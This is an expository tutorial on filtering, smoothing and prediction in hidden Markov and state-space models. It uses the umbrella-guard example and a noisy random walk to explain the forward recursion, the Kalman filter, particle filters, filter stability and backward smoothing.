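# Filtering, smoothing and prediction in hidden Markov models, and which of them online forecasting needs

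## Hidden states, observations and what is known at each moment

A hidden Markov model is a probability model of a *state* that changes over time and that nobody can see directly. People instead measure an *observation*, a noisy quantity that depends on the state. *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) gives many examples. A GPS receiver measures the arrival times of satellite signals and computes its position from them. An epidemiologist has imperfect measurements of an outbreak and wants to know how many people are infected.

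From a run of observations, one can estimate the state at the present moment (*filtering*), at an earlier moment (*smoothing*) or at a later one (*prediction*). Someone who issues forecasts while the data are still coming in seems to need filtering and prediction but not smoothing. Testing this plausible claim requires care about what the forecaster knows at each moment, so the model comes first.

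### The guard and the umbrella

Many teachers now use a small example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. A guard works in an underground installation. In the retelling in *Probabilistic Reasoning over Time* (Dietterich, 2003), the guard never goes outside but would like to know what the weather is. The guard's only evidence is whether the director comes in each morning with an umbrella.

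The weather is either rainy or dry. It stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.7 and changes with probability 0.3. The director carries an umbrella with probability 0.9 on a rainy day and 0.2 on a dry day. On day 0, before the first morning, rain and dry each have probability 0.5. The lecture slides *Hidden Markov models* use the same numbers. The guard knows all these probabilities but not the weather. The director arrives with an umbrella on days 1 and 2 and without one on day 3.

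What the guard needs is conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written p(A | B), is the part of B's probability that also belongs to A:

p(A | B) = p(A, B) / p(B),

where p(A, B) is the probability that both happen. Take a morning on which rain and dry are equally likely, and suppose the director turns up without an umbrella. Rain together with no umbrella has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dry weather together with no umbrella has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. So "no umbrella" has probability 0.45 in total, and the probability of rain given no umbrella is 0.05 / 0.45, or one in nine. The numbers in the model run from weather to umbrella, whereas the guard wants to go from umbrella to weather. Bayes' rule is the name for this reversal.

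The state at time t is x_t and the observation at time t is y_t. The whole subscript gives the time, so x_t+1 is the state one step after x_t. The notation y_1:t means all the observations from y_1 to y_t. In a conditional probability, the terms to the right of the bar are what the forecaster knows. On the morning of day 3, y_1:3 is (umbrella, umbrella, none), and p(x_3 = rain | y_1:3) is the probability of rain that day given all three mornings' observations.

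### The model and its two assumptions

Three ingredients define a hidden Markov model:

- an initial distribution p(x_0), here 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for dry;
- a transition rule p(x_t | x_t-1), here the 0.7 and 0.3;
- an observation rule p(y_t | x_t), here the 0.9 and 0.2.

Textbooks use different names for the last two. Särkkä and Svensson call them the "dynamic model" and "measurement model", and in the literature on discrete states the observation rule is usually called the "emission distribution".

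These ingredients are enough only because of two assumptions. The first is the Markov property. Given the present state, the next state does not depend on anything earlier, whether earlier states or earlier observations:

p(x_t | x_0:t-1, y_1:t-1) = p(x_t | x_t-1).

If the guard somehow learned that it rained yesterday, then a full diary of the weeks before would not change the 0.7 for rain today. The second assumption is that each observation depends only on the state at the same time:

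p(y_t | x_0:t, y_1:t-1) = p(y_t | x_t).

The director looks out of the window and decides. Yesterday's soaking has no influence, and neither does yesterday's umbrella.

Together the assumptions make the probability of any complete story a plain product. For days 0 to T it is

p(x_0:T, y_1:T) = p(x_0) × p(x_1 | x_0) p(y_1 | x_1) × … × p(x_T | x_T-1) p(y_T | x_T).

Suppose it rained on days 0, 1 and 2 and was dry on day 3, with the umbrellas as the guard saw them. The factors are 0.5 for the start, 0.7 × 0.9 for day 1, 0.7 × 0.9 for day 2 and 0.3 × 0.8 for day 3, and their product is about 0.048. If it also rained on day 3, the last pair of factors becomes 0.7 × 0.1 and the product falls to about 0.014. The sequence with a dry day 3 is therefore more than three times as probable as the one with rain, even though the weather is more likely to stay the same from one day to the next than to change.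 The guard can compute any estimate by adding up products of this kind and dividing.

Under the second assumption, the observations are independent of one another only once the states are given. Gutmann (2025), in *Exact Inference for Hidden Markov Models*, writes that the hidden variables explain all the dependencies between the visible ones. When the states are not given, the observations are dependent. An umbrella this morning makes rain more likely today, which makes rain, and therefore an umbrella, more likely tomorrow. A forecaster who never sees the state therefore has good reason to keep track of old observations.

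The slides *Hidden Markov models* note that real weather does not satisfy the first assumption exactly. They suggest either letting the next state depend on the last two or more states, or adding more to the state, such as temperature and pressure. The first fix is a case of the second, because a model in which tomorrow depends on today and yesterday becomes an ordinary Markov model when the "state" is the pair (today, yesterday). This makes the state larger, since two kinds of weather make four pairs.

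Feedback breaks the assumptions of a hidden Markov model in a different way. In a control system, an operator reads the instruments and then acts on the system, so the next state depends directly on past observations. Bannai and Kurisaki (2026), in *Bayesian Filters via the Stochastic Category*, point out that such models are not hidden Markov models in the standard sense, because the future is no longer independent of the past given the current state. They still derive filtering, prediction and smoothing for these models by treating the past observations as known parameters of each new step. The three kinds of estimate therefore also exist outside hidden Markov models, though they take their simplest form there.

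### A state that varies continuously

Weather with two values is convenient for arithmetic, but positions, temperatures and economic quantities vary continuously. The simplest example of that kind is a random walk seen through noise:

x_t+1 = x_t + w_t,
y_t = x_t + v_t.

At each step the state moves by a random amount w_t, and the observation is the state plus a random error v_t. All the w_t and v_t are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. Särkkä and Svensson use the same model, with the same variances, as a simple worked example. The starting state x_0 is also Gaussian.

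With these numbers, a single reading is not very informative. The change between two successive observations, y_t+1 − y_t, equals w_t + v_t+1 − v_t, and its variance is 3. Only one third of that variance comes from movement of the state, and the rest is measurement error. A forecaster who followed every change in the readings would mostly be reacting to error, but one who ignored the changes would lose track of the state, because a random walk has no usual level to which it returns. The weather in the umbrella model does keep returning to both its values, and this difference affects how far ahead prediction is useful.

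Both examples have the same structure. *Hidden Markov and State Space Models* (Bickel, Ritov and Ryden) treats them as one mathematical object, usually called a "hidden Markov model" when the state has finitely many values and a "state-space model" when it is continuous. *On the Relation of State Space Models and Hidden Markov Models* (Ghojogh, Sepanj and Ghojogh, 2026) reaches the same view of the structure and warns that recent language-processing architectures such as S4 and Mamba are also called state space models. Their internal state follows from the inputs by a fixed calculation with no randomness, so there is nothing to infer. For the models considered here, moving from discrete to continuous states mostly means replacing sums with integrals.

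The two names have separate histories. According to Kailath (1974), in *A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory*, Andrey Kolmogorov and Mark Krein worked out much of the theory of predicting stationary series (series whose statistical properties stay the same over time) around 1940. Norbert Wiener came to the subject independently while working on anti-aircraft fire, where the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be. He had explicit formulas by 1942 and published them openly in 1949, but they assumed a stationary signal and an infinitely long record of past observations. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman gave a recursive solution, which updates the previous estimate with each new measurement and does not require stationarity. Särkkä and Svensson credit Kalman's paper with much of the method's success in engineering, and note that Ruslan Stratonovich was developing the probabilistic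 approach in Russia at about the same time. Work on finite-state models began with Leonard Baum and colleagues, notably in *Statistical Inference for Probabilistic Functions of Finite State Markov Chains* (Baum and Petrie, 1966). Speech recognition researchers adopted these models in the 1970s. *Hidden Markov Processes* (Ephraim and Merhav, 2002) surveys later work that extended Baum and Petrie's results to continuous states and to observations of any kind.

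### Three targets, told apart by two times

Kailath distinguishes predicted, filtered and smoothed estimates by comparing the time of the quantity being estimated with the time at which the data end. In the table, the data end at time t, and the last column gives the matching question the guard might ask on the morning of day 3.

| Target | Time of the state | Last observation used | Symbol | The guard's question on day 3 |
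|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered distribution | t | t | p(x_t \| y_1:t) | Is it raining today? |
| Smoothed distribution | s, earlier than t | t | p(x_s \| y_1:t) | Did it rain on day 1? |
| State prediction | t+h, with h at least 1 | t | p(x_t+h \| y_1:t) | Will it rain on day 5? |

Each target is a probability distribution. For the guard, it is the probability of rain, and for the random walk, it is a bell curve with a centre and a width. The *horizon* h is the number of steps between the last observation and the time in question. Filtering and prediction need one forward pass through the data, and smoothing adds a backward pass.

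"Smoothing" here means estimating a past state with the help of later data. The result need not look smooth, unlike in everyday statistics, where smoothing means drawing a less jagged line through some points, which can be done without a model. "Prediction" in Gutmann's list covers both a future state and a future observation. The distinction matters because a future observation can eventually be compared with its prediction, while the state is never observed. The distribution of a future observation, p(y_t+h | y_1:t), is called the *forecast distribution*.

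*Robust Filtering* (2025), a dissertation on state estimation, ranks the three by expected accuracy, with smoothing first, filtering second and prediction last. This order makes sense because, for any given day, smoothing uses the most data and prediction the least. On day 2 the guard can only predict the weather of day 3. On day 3 the guard can make a filtered estimate, and from day 4 onwards a smoothed one. The extra evidence helps on average if the model is right, but not every time. For example, an umbrella carried on a dry day 4 can shift a correct estimate for day 3 in the wrong direction.

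So the filtered estimate uses only data available at the time it refers to, while the smoothed estimate also uses later data. Researchers often want the smoothed estimate. *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* (2025) uses recorded traffic to infer which mode of driving a person was in at each moment, so nobody in the study has to act before the recording ends. It concentrates on smoothing because the later part of the recording makes those inferences more accurate.

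### What "online" demands

An online forecaster does have to act before the recording ends, and this puts two conditions on the work.

A forecast of an observation must be issued before the observation arrives. A forecast for day 4 that the guard issues on day 3 may use only y_1:3. If the guard revises it after seeing the director on day 4, the revision is no longer a forecast of day 4, however well it describes that day.

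The other condition is that the time and memory needed for each new observation must stay below a fixed limit however long the record grows, because data keep arriving. Listing every possible weather history and calculating its probability by the product formula each morning would exceed any such limit. There are 16 histories from day 0 to day 3 and more than two billion by day 30, and each further day doubles the number. Särkkä and Svensson reject the full calculation for real-time use for this reason. They compute only the distributions of single states instead of the joint distribution of the whole history. This is enough to keep the filtered distribution within the limit. The slides *Hidden Markov models* show that updating it takes the same time and space on day 1,000 as on day 1.

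Smoothing stays within the limit if it re-estimates only a fixed number of past days each morning, such as the last five. Re-estimating every past day breaks the limit, because there is one more of them each morning. *Online Rolling Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), which deals with models too complicated for exact calculation, similarly says that online one can generally hope for at most the smoothed distribution of a fixed number of states, not of the entire path. A forecaster could therefore do some smoothing within the limit, so any case for leaving it out cannot rest on computation alone.

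## Filtering and one-step prediction

The standard method updates the umbrella guard's estimate each day without going back over the whole record. It alternates two calculations. Before the director arrives, the guard uses yesterday's filtered estimate to calculate the probability of rain today (prediction). After seeing the director, the guard adjusts that probability by Bayes' rule (correction). The result is today's filtered estimate, which the guard uses for the next morning's prediction.

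### Predict, then correct

Suppose the guard already has the filtered distribution p(x_t | y_1:t). The next state can follow any present state, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

p(x_t+1 | y_1:t) = Σ p(x_t+1 | x_t, y_1:t) p(x_t | y_1:t), summing over x_t.

By the Markov property, the old observations add nothing once x_t is given. The first factor is therefore just the transition rule, and this gives the prediction step:

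**predict:** p(x_t+1 | y_1:t) = Σ p(x_t+1 | x_t) p(x_t | y_1:t).

When y_t+1 arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each predicted probability by p(y_t+1 | x_t+1, y_1:t), the probability of the new observation in that state. The second assumption of the model removes y_1:t from this factor too, which leaves the observation rule:

**correct:** p(x_t+1 | y_1:t+1) = p(y_t+1 | x_t+1) p(x_t+1 | y_1:t) / Z_t+1.

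Dividing by Z_t+1, the sum of the numerator over all values of x_t+1, makes the new probabilities add up to one. Bechhoefer (2015), in *Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics*, derives the cycle in this form for physicists who measure single molecules with noisy instruments.

On day 1 the predicted probability of rain is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The director has an umbrella, so the guard computes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for rain and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for dry weather. Dividing 0.45 by their sum, 0.55, gives a filtered probability of rain of 0.818. For day 2 the prediction is 0.7 × 0.818 + 0.3 × 0.182 = 0.627. This is above one half even before the director appears, because rain tends to follow rain (UMBC course notes). The other figures come from the same two steps.

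| Day | Predicted probability of rain | What the guard sees | Z, the divisor | Filtered probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | umbrella | 0.550 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 0.627 | umbrella | 0.639 | 0.883 |
| 3 | 0.653 | no umbrella | 0.343 | 0.191 |

The guard's probability of rain on day 3, 0.191, is higher than the one in nine that even prior odds would give, because the two earlier umbrellas still raise it. Their effect is limited, though. If the director brought an umbrella every day for a year, the filtered probability of rain would rise towards 0.897 but no higher, because the weather has a 0.3 chance of changing each night. Bechhoefer finds a similar limit, about 0.85, in a two-state example with noisier observations.

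The prediction for day 4 is 0.7 × 0.191 + 0.3 × 0.809 = 0.376. Repeating the predict step, with no correction in between, gives predictions for later days.

### The divisor is a forecast

Z looks like a bookkeeping device, but it has a meaning of its own. On the morning of day 3, before the director arrives, the guard can compute the probability of seeing no umbrella: 0.653 × 0.1 + 0.347 × 0.8 = 0.343. This is the divisor that the correction uses a few minutes later. In general

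Z_t+1 = p(y_t+1 | y_1:t),

which is the probability that the one-step forecast distribution gave to what then happened.

The definition of conditional probability lets one split the probability of a whole series into such terms:

p(y_1:T) = p(y_1) × p(y_2 | y_1) × … × p(y_T | y_1:T-1) = Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T.

For the guard's three mornings, the product is 0.550 × 0.639 × 0.343 = 0.120. Adding the probabilities of all 16 possible weather histories would give the same number. The two histories worked out earlier, with probabilities 0.048 and 0.014, make up just over half of it.

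The probability that a model assigns to the observed data is its *likelihood*, which statisticians use to compare models and fit their parameters. Comparing two hidden Markov models by likelihood therefore means comparing their one-step forecasts, and it requires only the forward pass. For example, a rival to the guard's model might make each day rainy with probability 0.5, regardless of the day before. Its forecasts for what the guard saw are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45, and their product is 0.136, slightly better than the 0.120 from the guard's model. The guard's model had the better forecast on day 2, but its forecast was worse by a larger margin on day 3, when the weather seems to have changed. Three mornings are far too few to choose between the two models.

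### What each step costs, and what it keeps

With K possible states, the predict step needs K multiplications for each of K new states, or K² in all. The correction step needs another K. Slides from the University of Washington give a running time per step that grows with K² and memory that grows in proportion to K. Prediction takes four multiplications a day in the weather example and a million per step in a model with 1,000 states.

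The guard can throw away the umbrella record because the predict step uses y_1:t only through p(x_t | y_1:t). The probabilities in this distribution add up to one, so K − 1 numbers are enough to store it, or one number for the weather. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) cautions that although the recursion stores finitely many numbers, it is exact only if they have unlimited precision. A computer rounds them, and whether the rounding matters depends on what happens to small errors in later steps.

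Much of the literature uses a version called the *forward algorithm*, which leaves out the division and carries the joint probabilities p(x_t, y_1:t) from step to step. After day 1 these are 0.45 and 0.10, and after day 2 they are 0.3105 and 0.041. Their sum at any point is the likelihood so far, and dividing by that sum gives the filtered distribution. However, the joint probabilities keep shrinking. In the umbrella model they roughly halve each morning, so after about three years an ordinary computer would store them as zero. probml's *HMM filtering (forwards algorithm)* recommends dividing at every step for this reason, and also because normalised probabilities are easier to interpret and to approximate. The program can still compute the log-likelihood by adding up the logarithms of the Z values.

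### The Kalman filter

In the noisy random walk, the state can take any value, so the filter can't update a list of K probabilities. But if the filtered distribution is Gaussian today, the prediction and the next filtered distribution are Gaussian too, so the filter only has to store a mean and a variance. This special case of the predict-correct cycle is the Kalman filter.

Let today's filtered distribution have mean m and variance V. The state moves by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1, so the prediction for tomorrow has mean m and variance V + 1. Tomorrow's reading y contains an independent error of variance 1, so the forecast for y has mean m and variance V + 2. When the reading arrives, the correction is

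new mean = m + k(y − m), new variance = k, where k = (V + 1) / (V + 2).

The number k is the *Kalman gain*, the share of the forecast variance that comes from uncertainty about the state. The filter adjusts its estimate of the state by the same share of the forecast error. In general, the new variance is k times the variance of the measurement error, which is 1 here, so the new variance equals k.

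The variance settles down quickly. If the starting state is known exactly, V begins at 0 and then runs through 1/2, 3/5, 8/13 and 21/34. If the starting state is almost completely unknown, V is close to 1 after the first reading and then runs through roughly 2/3, 5/8 and 13/21. Both sequences approach the value that the update leaves unchanged:

V = (V + 1) / (V + 2), or V² + V − 1 = 0, so V = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

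In the steady state, the variance of the state is 1.618 just before each observation and 0.618 just after it. A single reading has an error variance of 1, so including the older readings reduces the variance by 38 per cent. The fractions are ratios of Fibonacci numbers, and 1.618 is the golden ratio. Adam, Assimakis and Farina (2015) derive the conditions under which the same pattern appears in models with several dimensions.

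Suppose the current mean is 10 and the next reading is 13. The filter moves its mean by 0.618 × 3, to about 11.85. Over many steps, the mean becomes a weighted average of all readings so far, with weights of 0.618 on the latest, 0.236 on the one before, then 0.090 and so on, each 0.382 times the previous weight. TU Berlin's *Steady-State Kalman Filter and the DARE* describes the Kalman filter as the recursive form of the causal Wiener filter, which uses only past and present data. The recursion comes very close to the Wiener filter's weights after a handful of steps, without the infinitely long record that the Wiener filter assumes.

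The Kalman filter's variance never depends on the readings, so an engineer can compute it before any data arrive. In the example, a reading of 30 would raise the mean by more than 12 but leave the stated variance at 0.618. This property does not carry over to other models. The guard's confidence, for example, rises and falls with what the director does.

### The particle filter

For most models that are neither finite nor linear and Gaussian, the integral in the predict step has no usable formula. A *particle filter* replaces the distribution with a large sample of possible states, called particles, each with a weight. Launay, Philippe and Lamarche (2018), in *On particle filters applied to electricity load forecasting*, set out the method before using it on French electricity demand. The simplest version, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 1993 as the bootstrap filter, repeats these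 steps:

- **Move.** Each particle draws a new state at random from the transition rule. The particles now represent the prediction.
- **Weight.** The program multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation in that particle's state, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The weighted particles represent the filtered distribution.
- **Resample.** The program draws a new set of particles from the old one, with chances proportional to the weights, and makes all the weights equal again. Heavy particles usually get several copies, and many light ones disappear.

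A particle filter is unnecessary with only two kinds of weather, but the example shows what the weights do. If the guard uses 1,000 particles, about 500 of them are "rain" on day 1 after the move. Seeing the umbrella gives each of these a weight of 0.9 and each "dry" particle a weight of 0.2. The "rain" particles then hold 450 of the total weight of 550, or 0.818, which matches the exact filtered probability. The average weight, 0.55, estimates Z_1, so a particle filter also estimates the likelihood as it runs.

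Without the resampling step, the weights multiply from day to day and become more and more unequal. Launay and colleagues warn that after a few iterations all but one of them may be close to zero. This is *weight degeneracy*, and it means that nearly all the computing goes into particles that contribute nothing. The usual measure of it is the *effective sample size*,

ESS = 1 / (w_1² + w_2² + … + w_M²),

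where w_1 to w_M are the rescaled weights of the M particles. It equals M when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. For the guard's 1,000 particles, without resampling, it comes to about 712 after day 1, 515 after day 2 and 295 after day 3. Resampling takes time and adds some randomness of its own, so many programs do it only when the effective sample size drops below a threshold. According to Launay and colleagues, the most common threshold is half the number of particles, which the guard's filter would first cross on day 3.

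Effective sample size measures only how equal the weights are, so a high value does not prove that the filter is working. If every particle is far from the true state and all of them fit the observation about equally badly, the value will still be high.

Particle filtering is harder when the state has many dimensions, because few random moves land near states that fit the next observation. One remedy is to take that observation into account when moving the particles, and to adjust the weights to compensate. *Online Rolling Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo* extends this by rerunning a window of the most recent observations several times at each time step to learn where to steer the particles. The paper tests the method on linear Gaussian models with states of between 2 and 64 dimensions, where the Kalman filter gives the exact answer. It uses 1,000 particles for the new method and 320,000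 for the bootstrap filter, to keep the amount of computation comparable. In the harder version of the test, the new method's likelihood estimates were more accurate and more stable at nearly every number of dimensions tested. Going back over recent data can therefore help even when the present state is the only target, but here it helps by reducing the particles' random error, so a filter that computed the answer exactly would gain nothing from it.

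### Exact is not always online

A forecaster can have a formula for the filtered distribution and still be unable to keep up with the data. Rimella, Fasano and Rebaudo (2026), in *Online Inference for Dynamic Categorical Regression*, study a model of people choosing among several options, such as hotels, in which the hidden state is the changing influence of factors such as price. They prove that the filtered and predictive distributions are always unified skew-normal, and they give exact update formulas. However, the description of the distribution gets longer with every choice, and the computation needed to draw samples from it grows exponentially with the total number of observations so far. This exceeds the limit on computation in online work.

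They therefore propose two approximations. *Assumed density filtering* performs the correction, then replaces the result with a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance before the next step. *Expectation propagation* also approximates the contribution of each single observation, so the computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of new observations.

In the smallest test, with 10 time points and about 10 observations at each, the exact method averaged 55 hours on the 27 of 48 data sets it finished within a 96-hour limit. Assumed density filtering took 7 seconds, expectation propagation 18 seconds and a bootstrap particle filter 38 minutes. Assumed density filtering and expectation propagation were also closer to the exact answer, with average distances of 0.021 and 0.039, against 0.100 for the particle filter, on a scale where the state's standard deviation is 1. With 50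 time points and about 50 observations at each, expectation propagation was about 13 times faster than assumed density filtering. The particle filter has to compute a difficult integral for each particle and observation in this model, so the comparison with it would look different in a model where the probability of an observation is easy to compute.

It is not obvious that this works over a long series. Each step starts from a slightly wrong distribution and adds its own error, so one might expect the errors to accumulate.

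### How a filter forgets its mistakes

The simplest mistake to study is a wrong starting distribution. Two guards use the same model and see the same director, but one is certain that it rained on day 0 and the other that it was dry. Their probabilities of rain are 0.913 and 0.659 after the first umbrella, 0.899 and 0.853 after the second, and 0.195 and 0.183 after the morning without an umbrella. The gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.01 in three days. A filter is *stable* if such gaps shrink to zero as observations accumulate.

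In this model, the prediction step multiplies any gap in the probability of rain by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The correction step can widen the gap, but by no more than about 7 per cent, because predictions always lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Together the two steps multiply the gap by at most 0.43 a day, whatever the director does. After ten days, less than 0.0003 of the original gap remains.

This is exponential forgetting. *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026) assumes the same for finite models in general, so that after n steps the filters from any two starting states differ by at most a constant times γ^n, for some γ below 1. In the umbrella model, γ = 0.43 works. The paper compares this with a version based on inequalities from Boyen and Koller (1998), in which the rate depends on how much the transition rule mixes the states. This mixing is measured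 by the overlap between two current states, which is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities of moving there. For rain and dry weather the overlap is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and one minus the overlap is the 0.4 from the predict step.

The same arithmetic explains why small errors at every step need not accumulate without limit. If each morning's calculation adds an error of at most e, and earlier errors are multiplied by 0.43 each day, the total error can never exceed e × (1 + 0.43 + 0.43² + …), or about 1.75e. A guard who rounds the probability of rain to two decimals every day, an error of at most 0.005, will never be more than 0.009 away from the exact answer. Errors from replacing a distribution with a simpler one stay limited in the same way, provided that each replacement adds only a small error.

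For the random walk, the filter instead forgets its initial distribution through the correction step alone. If two filters' means differ by 5, they still differ by 5 after the predict step. In the steady state, each reading multiplies this gap by 1 − 0.618 = 0.382, so after five readings less than 1 per cent of it is left. *Forgetting of the initial distribution for non-ergodic Hidden Markov Chains* (2008) studies this situation for more general models in which the hidden state never settles down.

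Mehta (2026), in *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models*, covers both routes for finite models. Provided that the two starting distributions rule out the same states, any one of these conditions guarantees stability:

- The state itself forgets its start (it is *ergodic*), and every observation has some probability in every state.
- The model is *observable*: two different starting distributions always lead to different probabilities for the observations, so enough data can tell them apart.
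- The model is *detectable*, and every observation has some probability in every state. Detectable means that any difference the observations cannot reveal dies out by itself.

An example that Mehta takes from Thomas Kaijser shows that the requirement that every observation be possible in every state is needed. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, lie in a circle. At each step the state either stays the same or moves to the next number, each with probability one half. The observation is always 0 in states 1 and 3, and always 1 in states 2 and 4. The probability of each state approaches one quarter wherever the chain starts, but the filter never stops depending on its starting distribution.

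To see why, suppose the first observation is 0, and one filter gives probability 0.9 to state 1 and 0.1 to state 3, while another gives 0.5 to each. If the next observation is 1, the state must have moved, and the probabilities move with it to states 2 and 4. If it is 0, the state must have stayed, and the probabilities don't change. The observations show every move but not which side of the circle the state is on, so the two filters stay 0.4 apart forever. If they ignored the observations, the initial error would fade.

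Mehta notes that giving every reading some chance of being wrong restores stability. The smaller that chance, however, the longer the filter takes to forget its starting guess, so with a nearly error-free instrument of this kind, a bad guess could still affect forecasts for a long time.

General guarantees of forgetting are harder to prove when states are continuous. Early proofs of exponential forgetting assumed that the next state has roughly the same distribution whatever the current state is. Douc, Fort and colleagues point out in *Forgetting of the initial distribution for Hidden Markov Models* that this assumption fails even for linear Gaussian models, because two states very far apart lead to next states that are also far apart. They assume this similarity only within bounded regions, and also assume that observations make distant states implausible often enough. Under these conditions,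 they prove exponential forgetting for some models but can guarantee only a slower, polynomial rate for others.

Extreme observations also make it hard to bound accumulated error. *Diffusion-Score-Based Joint Topology Identification and Generative Particle Filtering* (2026) bounds how much a single correction can magnify an existing error. With Gaussian noise, no fixed bound holds forever, because some observation will eventually exceed any limit. The bound does hold if the noise is limited in size. It also holds with high probability over a fixed number of steps, but it becomes weaker as that number grows.

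Douc and colleagues also show that a filter can forget its starting point even when the observations do not come from its model, for example because its transition probabilities are wrong. This helps somewhat in practice, but it does not make the filter accurate. Two guards who both believe that the weather changes with probability 0.1, when it is really 0.3, will soon agree with each other and still be wrong. Stability limits how long each error lasts, but the wrong transition rule adds a new one every morning. *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* (2026) builds its treatment of wrong models on this stability.

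## Smoothing and the most likely path

A filter estimates the weather on day 2 from the evidence available that day and does not revise the estimate later. The guard's probability of rain on day 2, 0.883, is based on seeing an umbrella on each of the first two days. On day 3 the director arrives without one. Day 3 is therefore likely to be dry, and because the weather usually lasts from one day to the next, rain on day 2 is a little less likely than the guard thought. Smoothing uses the day 3 observation to calculate the revised probability for day 2.

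### The backward pass

Take a past time s and a record that ends at time T. The filter has already dealt with y_1:s. Bayes' rule brings in the rest of the record just as it brings in a single new observation, by multiplying the probability of each state by the probability of the later observations in that case:

p(x_s | y_1:T) ∝ p(x_s | y_1:s) × p(y_s+1:T | x_s).

The sign ∝ means that the two sides are equal once the right-hand side is divided by its sum over all states. The last factor does not depend on the old observations because of the Markov property.

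Call that last factor b_s(x_s). A program computes it from the end of the record towards the start. At time T no later observations remain, so b_T = 1 for every state. For earlier times,

b_s(x_s) = Σ p(x_s+1 | x_s) p(y_s+1 | x_s+1) b_s+1(x_s+1), summing over x_s+1.

Each term in the sum corresponds to one possible next state. It is the probability of moving to that state, times the probability of the next observation given that state, times the probability of all later observations given that state.

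If it rained on day 2, the probability of no umbrella on day 3 is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. If day 2 was dry, it is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. Multiplying these by the filtered probabilities for day 2 gives 0.883 × 0.31 = 0.274 for rain and 0.117 × 0.59 = 0.069 for dry weather, so the smoothed probability of rain on day 2 is 0.274 / (0.274 + 0.069) = 0.799. One more backward step gives the smoothed probability for day 1.

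| Day | Filtered probability of rain | b if rain | b if dry | Smoothed probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.231 | 0.166 | 0.862 |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.310 | 0.590 | 0.799 |
| 3 | 0.191 | 1 | 1 | 0.191 |

The b values are not probabilities of states and need not add up to one. Only their ratio matters.

The umbrella on day 2 raises the probability for day 1 from 0.818 to 0.883, and the missing umbrella on day 3 lowers it to 0.862. The missing umbrella lowers the probability for day 2 by 0.084 but the probability for day 1 by only 0.021, because the weather had an extra night to change.

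On day 3, the last day, the smoothed and filtered probabilities are the same, so smoothing can't improve the estimate of the current state. Zucchini and MacDonald (2009), in *Forecasting, decoding and state prediction*, point out that this equality always holds at the last time point, because the backward factor there is 1 for every state.

The backward pass costs about as much computing as the forward pass, but it needs the filtered distribution for every day, so the guard can no longer throw old results away. Another version of it never uses the observations a second time. It compares the current estimate for the next day with what the filter had predicted for that day:

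p(x_s | y_1:T) = p(x_s | y_1:s) × Σ p(x_s+1 | x_s) p(x_s+1 | y_1:T) / p(x_s+1 | y_1:s).

On day 2 the guard predicted rain for day 3 with probability 0.653. The estimate is now 0.191, so the ratio of the new estimate to the prediction is 0.292. For dry weather the ratio is 2.335. The smoothed probability of rain on day 2 is therefore 0.883 × (0.7 × 0.292 + 0.3 × 2.335) = 0.799, the same value as before. In linear Gaussian models this version needs only means and variances, and engineers call it the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother.

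### Fixed interval, fixed point and fixed lag

*Fixed-interval* smoothing estimates every state in a finished record, as in the table, so it suits an analyst who has all the data.

*Fixed-point* smoothing updates the estimate of one past state as new data arrive. A guard who has bet on whether it rained on day 1 needs the successive estimates 0.818, 0.883 and 0.862. A program can compute these without rerunning the backward pass, by carrying forward the joint distribution of day 1's weather and today's. It must store K² numbers instead of K, however long the record gets.

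At each step, *fixed-lag* smoothing estimates the state L steps back. With L = 1, the guard estimates each day's weather on the following morning. The probability of rain is 0.883 for day 1 and 0.799 for day 2, and the guard never revises either number. The program needs only the last few filtered distributions.

When the calculation is exact, a longer lag delays the estimate but never makes it less accurate on average. In a particle filter, a longer lag can make it less accurate. The simplest way to smooth with one is to trace each surviving particle back to its ancestors, but repeated resampling leaves fewer distinct ancestors the further back one goes. Kitagawa and Sato proposed a fixed lag in 2001 as a remedy. *Online Rolling Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo* explains that a lag that is too short biases the estimate by leaving out useful observations, while one that is too long makes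 it noisy by bringing back the shortage of ancestors. In practice lags of 20 to 50 steps are often enough, but with a fixed lag the error doesn't vanish even with unlimited particles.

### What later data buy

The noisy random walk shows how quickly the benefit of waiting runs out. Its filtered variance in the steady state is V = 0.618, and the variance of the prediction one step ahead is V + 1 = 1.618. Let S_next be the variance of the next state's estimate, given whatever data are now available. The backward step for this model gives

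smoothed variance = V + g² (S_next − (V + 1)), where g = V / (V + 1) = 0.382.

With one further observation, S_next is the filtered variance of the next state, 0.618. The bracket is then −1, and the smoothed variance is 0.618 − 0.146 = 0.472. Using 0.472 as S_next gives the variance with two further observations, and so on.

| Further observations | Variance of the estimate | Share of the possible gain |
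|---|---|---|
| 0 (filtered) | 0.618 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.472 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.451 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.448 | 99.7% |
| All | 0.447 | 100% |

Each further observation reduces the remaining gain to a fraction g² = 0.146 of its previous size. The smoothed variance approaches 1/√5, about 28 per cent below the filtered variance.

The smoothed mean is a weighted average of earlier, current and later readings. The reading at the time being estimated gets a weight of 0.447, its two neighbours get 0.171 each, and the weights keep shrinking by a factor of 0.382 per step in both directions. The filter has no later readings, so it gives the latest one a weight of 0.618, and more of that reading's error enters the estimate.

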